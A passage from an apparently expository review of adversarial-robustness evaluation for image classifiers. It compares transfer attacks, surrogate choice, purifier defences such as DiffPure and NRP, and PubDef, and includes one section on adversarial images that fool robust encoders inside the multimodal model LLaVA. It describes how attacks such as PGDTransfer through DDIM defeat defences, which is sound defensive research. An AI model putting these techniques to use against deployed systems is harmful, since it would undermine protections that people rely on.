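Transfer results can also rank defences wrongly. ResNet-18 is easier to break than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, but all ten transfer attacks succeed less often on ResNet-18. Some of these differences are within sampling error, and the ten results aren't independent because they use the same photographs. Still, ResNet-50 probably resembles the surrogate more closely, which would make it look weaker than it is.

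Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable proxy for black-box robustness. The table broadly supports this, since the two models that do best under AutoAttack also resist transfer attacks best. But the proxy fails for one defence, which combines a robust model with an undefended one. That defence ranks second on RobustBench, yet several attacks, including MI-FGSM and DI, succeed on it more often than on models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suggest that images made on undefended surrogates exploit the undefended model within it.

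### Surrogates that match the defence

The low transfer rates in the table come from undefended surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated the test with two versions of WideResNet-101-2, one undefended and one robust. For attacks that need several surrogates, they used undefended models in one case and added a robust Swin-B in the other.

Undefended surrogates outperformed robust ones by an average of 35.2 points against an undefended ResNet-50, but robust surrogates did better by about 6.4 points against robust victims, a large relative gain when most success rates are near 1%. On Swin-L, switching to robust surrogates raised the success rate of GHOST, an attack that varies the surrogate's skip connections, from 0.53% to 8.16%. BASES, which also queries the victim, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. LGV and UAP gained little. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training weakens the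 surrogate's robustness.

The choice of surrogate explains only part of the gap, since even 12.55% is less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. But the claim that simple adversarial training is enough against most black-box attacks depends on the attacker choosing a poor surrogate. A transfer test of a robust model should include at least one robust surrogate.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that methods for making models robust leave them with the same weaknesses. If so, someone who breaks one public defence could attack private ones of the same type. The paper has four controls for other causes of transfer: the 4/255 budget, the targeted attacks at 16/255, the all-correct filter on images, and tests that pair a robust and an undefended model of the same architecture to see whether architecture alone causes transfer.

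Adversarial images transfer poorly between undefended and robust models even when both have the same architecture. At 4/255, images made on an undefended ResNet-50 fool a robust ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time across seven attacks, and images made on the robust model fool the undefended one at most 6.4% of the time. Djilani and colleagues similarly found that images made on an undefended WideResNet-50-2 barely affected a robust model with the same architecture.

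Transfer among four robust classifiers is higher but still modest. Plain PGD succeeds on 5.8% of images on average, and on 13.6% from Swin-B to ViT-B, the best pair. White-box PGD succeeds on 14.2% to 42.0%, depending on the victim.

The paper's main argument for shared weaknesses is that OPS, the best transfer attack on undefended models, does no better here than PGD, at 5.9%. If a simple attack transfers as well as a sophisticated one, the cause may be in the models. But OPS also works poorly on its own robust surrogates, with white-box success of 4.4% to 17.4%, and both attacks ran for ten steps. Giving OPS more steps would show whether it has lost its advantage over PGD.

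The effect is stronger for robust image encoders inside a multimodal model. The researchers kept the language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fixed and changed only the image encoder. Images made with one robust encoder, FARE, caused wrong answers with another, SimCLIP, in 11.6% of cases, nearly as often as a white-box attack on SimCLIP (12.8%). Images made with ordinary CLIP caused wrong answers in at most 0.6% of cases with any robust encoder.

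These results support the idea of shared weaknesses, but the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for adversarially trained classifiers, since on average about 94% of the images fail to transfer from one to another. The paper's evidence on purifiers, which clean an image before classifying it, is much more worrying.

### NRP and DiffPure at 16/255

Zhao and colleagues found that two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure, fail against nearly opposite sets of attacks. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the adversarial perturbation. The table gives success rates for perturbations of up to 16/255. These rates include errors the model makes without any attack, which account for up to 9.8 percentage points with NRP and 8.3 with DiffPure.

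| Attack | Type | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| DI | Input augmentation | 81.4% | 16.1% |
| PI | Momentum | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| MI | Momentum | 49.4% | 21.4% |
| RFA | Robust surrogate | 21.0% | 69.4% |
| GAP | Generator | 2.0% | 16.8% |
| BIA | Generator | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| CDA | Generator | 3.9% | 62.0% |

They attribute the pattern to what each defence learned to remove. NRP was trained on images from an attack on intermediate features, which produces smooth, low-frequency perturbations, so it removes the smooth patterns of generator attacks but not fine-grained noise. DiffPure learned to remove random noise, which is fine-grained, so it removes fine patterns but leaves smooth ones.

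Smoothness could affect whether an attack survives DiffPure. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels out of 255, averaging it over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the standard deviation to about 8 levels. An attack that raises the whole block by 16 levels shifts the average by twice that, so it will often survive. If the attack instead raises half the pixels by 16 and lowers the other half by 16, the average doesn't change and the pattern disappears in the noise.

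The explanation fits CDA, RFA, PGD and DI, but not every attack. GAP and BIA are also generator attacks, yet they do no better against DiffPure than MI does. MI and PI are closely related, but PI beats NRP almost twice as often as MI does. A direct test would split each perturbation into a smooth part and a fine part and test each separately against the defences. If the explanation is right, the smooth part should defeat DiffPure and the fine part should defeat NRP, whichever attack they came from.

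Whatever the explanation, a researcher who tested NRP only with generator attacks, or DiffPure only with PGD and DI, would report a strong defence. HGD, another purifier in the evaluation, fails against all 25 attack versions, each of which succeeds at least 67.8% of the time.

### DiffPure at its own budget

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, because *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced it, reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. They also write that their attacks stay within the limits claimed for DiffPure, but that seems to be wrong. The usual ImageNet budget for DiffPure is 4/255, which *DiffAttack* (2023) used to compare its own attack with the one from the DiffPure paper, and 16/255 is four times as large. In the calculation above, a smooth shift of 4 levels is only half the size of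 the averaged noise, so DiffPure could plausibly remove it.

The white-box check therefore doesn't apply to the 62.0% and 69.4% results. They show that DiffPure breaks when an attacker can make larger changes, which matters to anyone deploying it. They don't contradict a claim about 4/255. Athalye and colleagues advise researchers to say explicitly when they are testing a defence outside its original limits.

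Other evidence shows that DiffPure's early white-box tests were too weak. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times for each image, so an attacker needs a lot of memory to compute the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) reports that even later attacks designed to get round this problem were still too weak. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the DiffPure paper's own attack left one classifier with 70.64% accuracy, and *DiffAttack* left it with 46.88%.

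*Shared Vulnerabilities* reports the missing result for ImageNet at 4/255. Its attack, PGDTransfer, creates adversarial images using gradients through DDIM, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, few enough to make the gradients practical to compute. The attack runs PGD for 40 steps and averages over five random runs of the purifier at each step. The table gives its success rates against DiffPure placed in front of an otherwise undefended ResNet-50.

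| How the attacker makes the images | Success on DiffPure, 4/255 |
|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier, ignoring the purifier | 6.0% |
| PGDTransfer through a mean filter | 7.4% |
| BPDA, with random runs averaged | 15.8% |
| PGDTransfer through DDIM | 63.6% |

BPDA, which the DiffPure paper used in its own evaluation, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. That works for a simple filter but not for a diffusion model, which alters even clean images considerably. The white-box check is meant to catch gaps like the one between 15.8% and 63.6%. At this budget, DiffPure with that classifier correctly classifies at most 36.4% of the test images, even if its accuracy is higher under a weaker attack.

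So Zhao and colleagues' verdict on DiffPure was right, but their own experiment didn't establish it.

Images made through DDIM also fooled seven other purifiers. Averaged over all eight purifiers, PGDTransfer succeeds on 79.5% of images and plain PGD on 16.5%. The paper's 80.4% average for PGDTransfer also includes the undefended classifier.

The paper says its experiments use only images that every system classifies correctly, yet it lists the mean filter's clean accuracy as 87.0%. A mean filter is deterministic, so either that figure comes from other images or the experimenters didn't fully apply the rule. In the second case, clean errors would account for most of plain PGD's 6.0% on DiffPure, but at most 4.8 points of PGDTransfer's 63.6%.

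A real attacker might not do as well against a private purifier. In all these tests, the surrogate and the victim use the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker knows the classifier exactly. DDIM also adds noise at the same level as DiffPure. The researchers reply that a shared classifier can't be the whole cause, because images made through a mean filter barely affect DiffPure. That shows a shared classifier isn't enough for transfer, but transfer might still require one. Repeating the test with ViT-B behind the victim's purifier would test whether it does.

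### PubDef, a defence against transfer alone

Most defences aim to resist an attacker with full access. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, consider that attacker unrealistic and defend only against transfer from public models. They assume that the attacker

- has full access to every public model for the same task
- can't train or fine-tune a network
- can submit one or more images, but can't run an attack that depends on many queries.

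The owner has to keep the model's weights and training data secret and use other measures, such as rate limits, to stop query attacks.

PubDef trains a model on ordinary photographs and on images transferred from a few public models. If $x'_i$ is the image from the $i$-th combination of surrogate and attack, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that combination, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_i), y)\Big]$$

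Ordinary adversarial training involves attacking the model repeatedly as it changes. PubDef's images come from fixed public models, so they can all be made in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this roughly halves the training time over 50 passes through the data.

For ImageNet, one study trained a ResNet-50 on adversarial images generated with PGD on only three public models, each trained in a different way. It then tested the ResNet-50 against 11 attacks run on each of 24 public models, or 264 combinations, and reported accuracy under the most damaging combination.

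| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's accuracy under attack is given as 62% in the abstract and 62.3% in the introduction. Its accuracy was 70.6% against the combinations used in training and 7.6 points lower against attacks not used in training. That drop is small given how few of the 264 combinations it was trained on.

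PubDef resists hundreds of transfer attacks, but white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. This is the clearest demonstration that surviving transfer attacks doesn't show robustness. The result doesn't contradict the paper's claim, which excludes white-box attackers. It also isn't a case of gradient masking, because the white-box attack works far better than the transfer attacks.

Query attacks are a more realistic danger. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of an adversarially trained model with the same noise. However, the noise lowered PubDef's accuracy on clean inputs to 88.9%.

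Zhao and colleagues evaluated PubDef and got much worse results than the original paper. PubDef's clean error was only 4.6%, but PGD succeeded on 48.7% of images, DI on 85.5% and GAPF on 99.3%. These results aren't comparable with the original ones because Zhao and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, while the original paper used 4/255, as they acknowledge in a footnote. GAPF also violates another of PubDef's assumptions, because the attacker has to train a generator unless someone has already published one. DI on a public ResNet-50 satisfies every assumption except the budget.

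These results are consistent with the claim of 63.0% at 4/255, but they show how narrow the protection is. Against AT, the adversarially trained model in the same evaluation, DI succeeds on only 22.9% of images, and AT misclassifies nearly all of those even without an attack. AT was trained for 8/255, so the attack exceeded its intended budget too, yet it held up far better. A buyer who can't be sure that attackers will keep their changes small should prefer AT, despite its lower clean accuracy.

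The claim at 4/255 still needs a harder test. Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker picks one combination of surrogate and attack for all images. But they also allow several submissions, and an attacker who tried a different combination each time could fool the model on any image for which at least one of the 264 combinations works. Accuracy measured this way would be at most 63.0% and could be much lower. The single-attempt figure suits a login system that locks out an attacker after one failure, but not a website that accepts repeated uploads.

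PubDef's threat model covers every public model, including those released since 2023, which the 24 models in the test can't represent. A fair attempt to refute PubDef would therefore keep the perturbation budget at 4/255, use newer public models as surrogates, and count an image as safe only if the defended model classifies it correctly under every combination of surrogate and attack.
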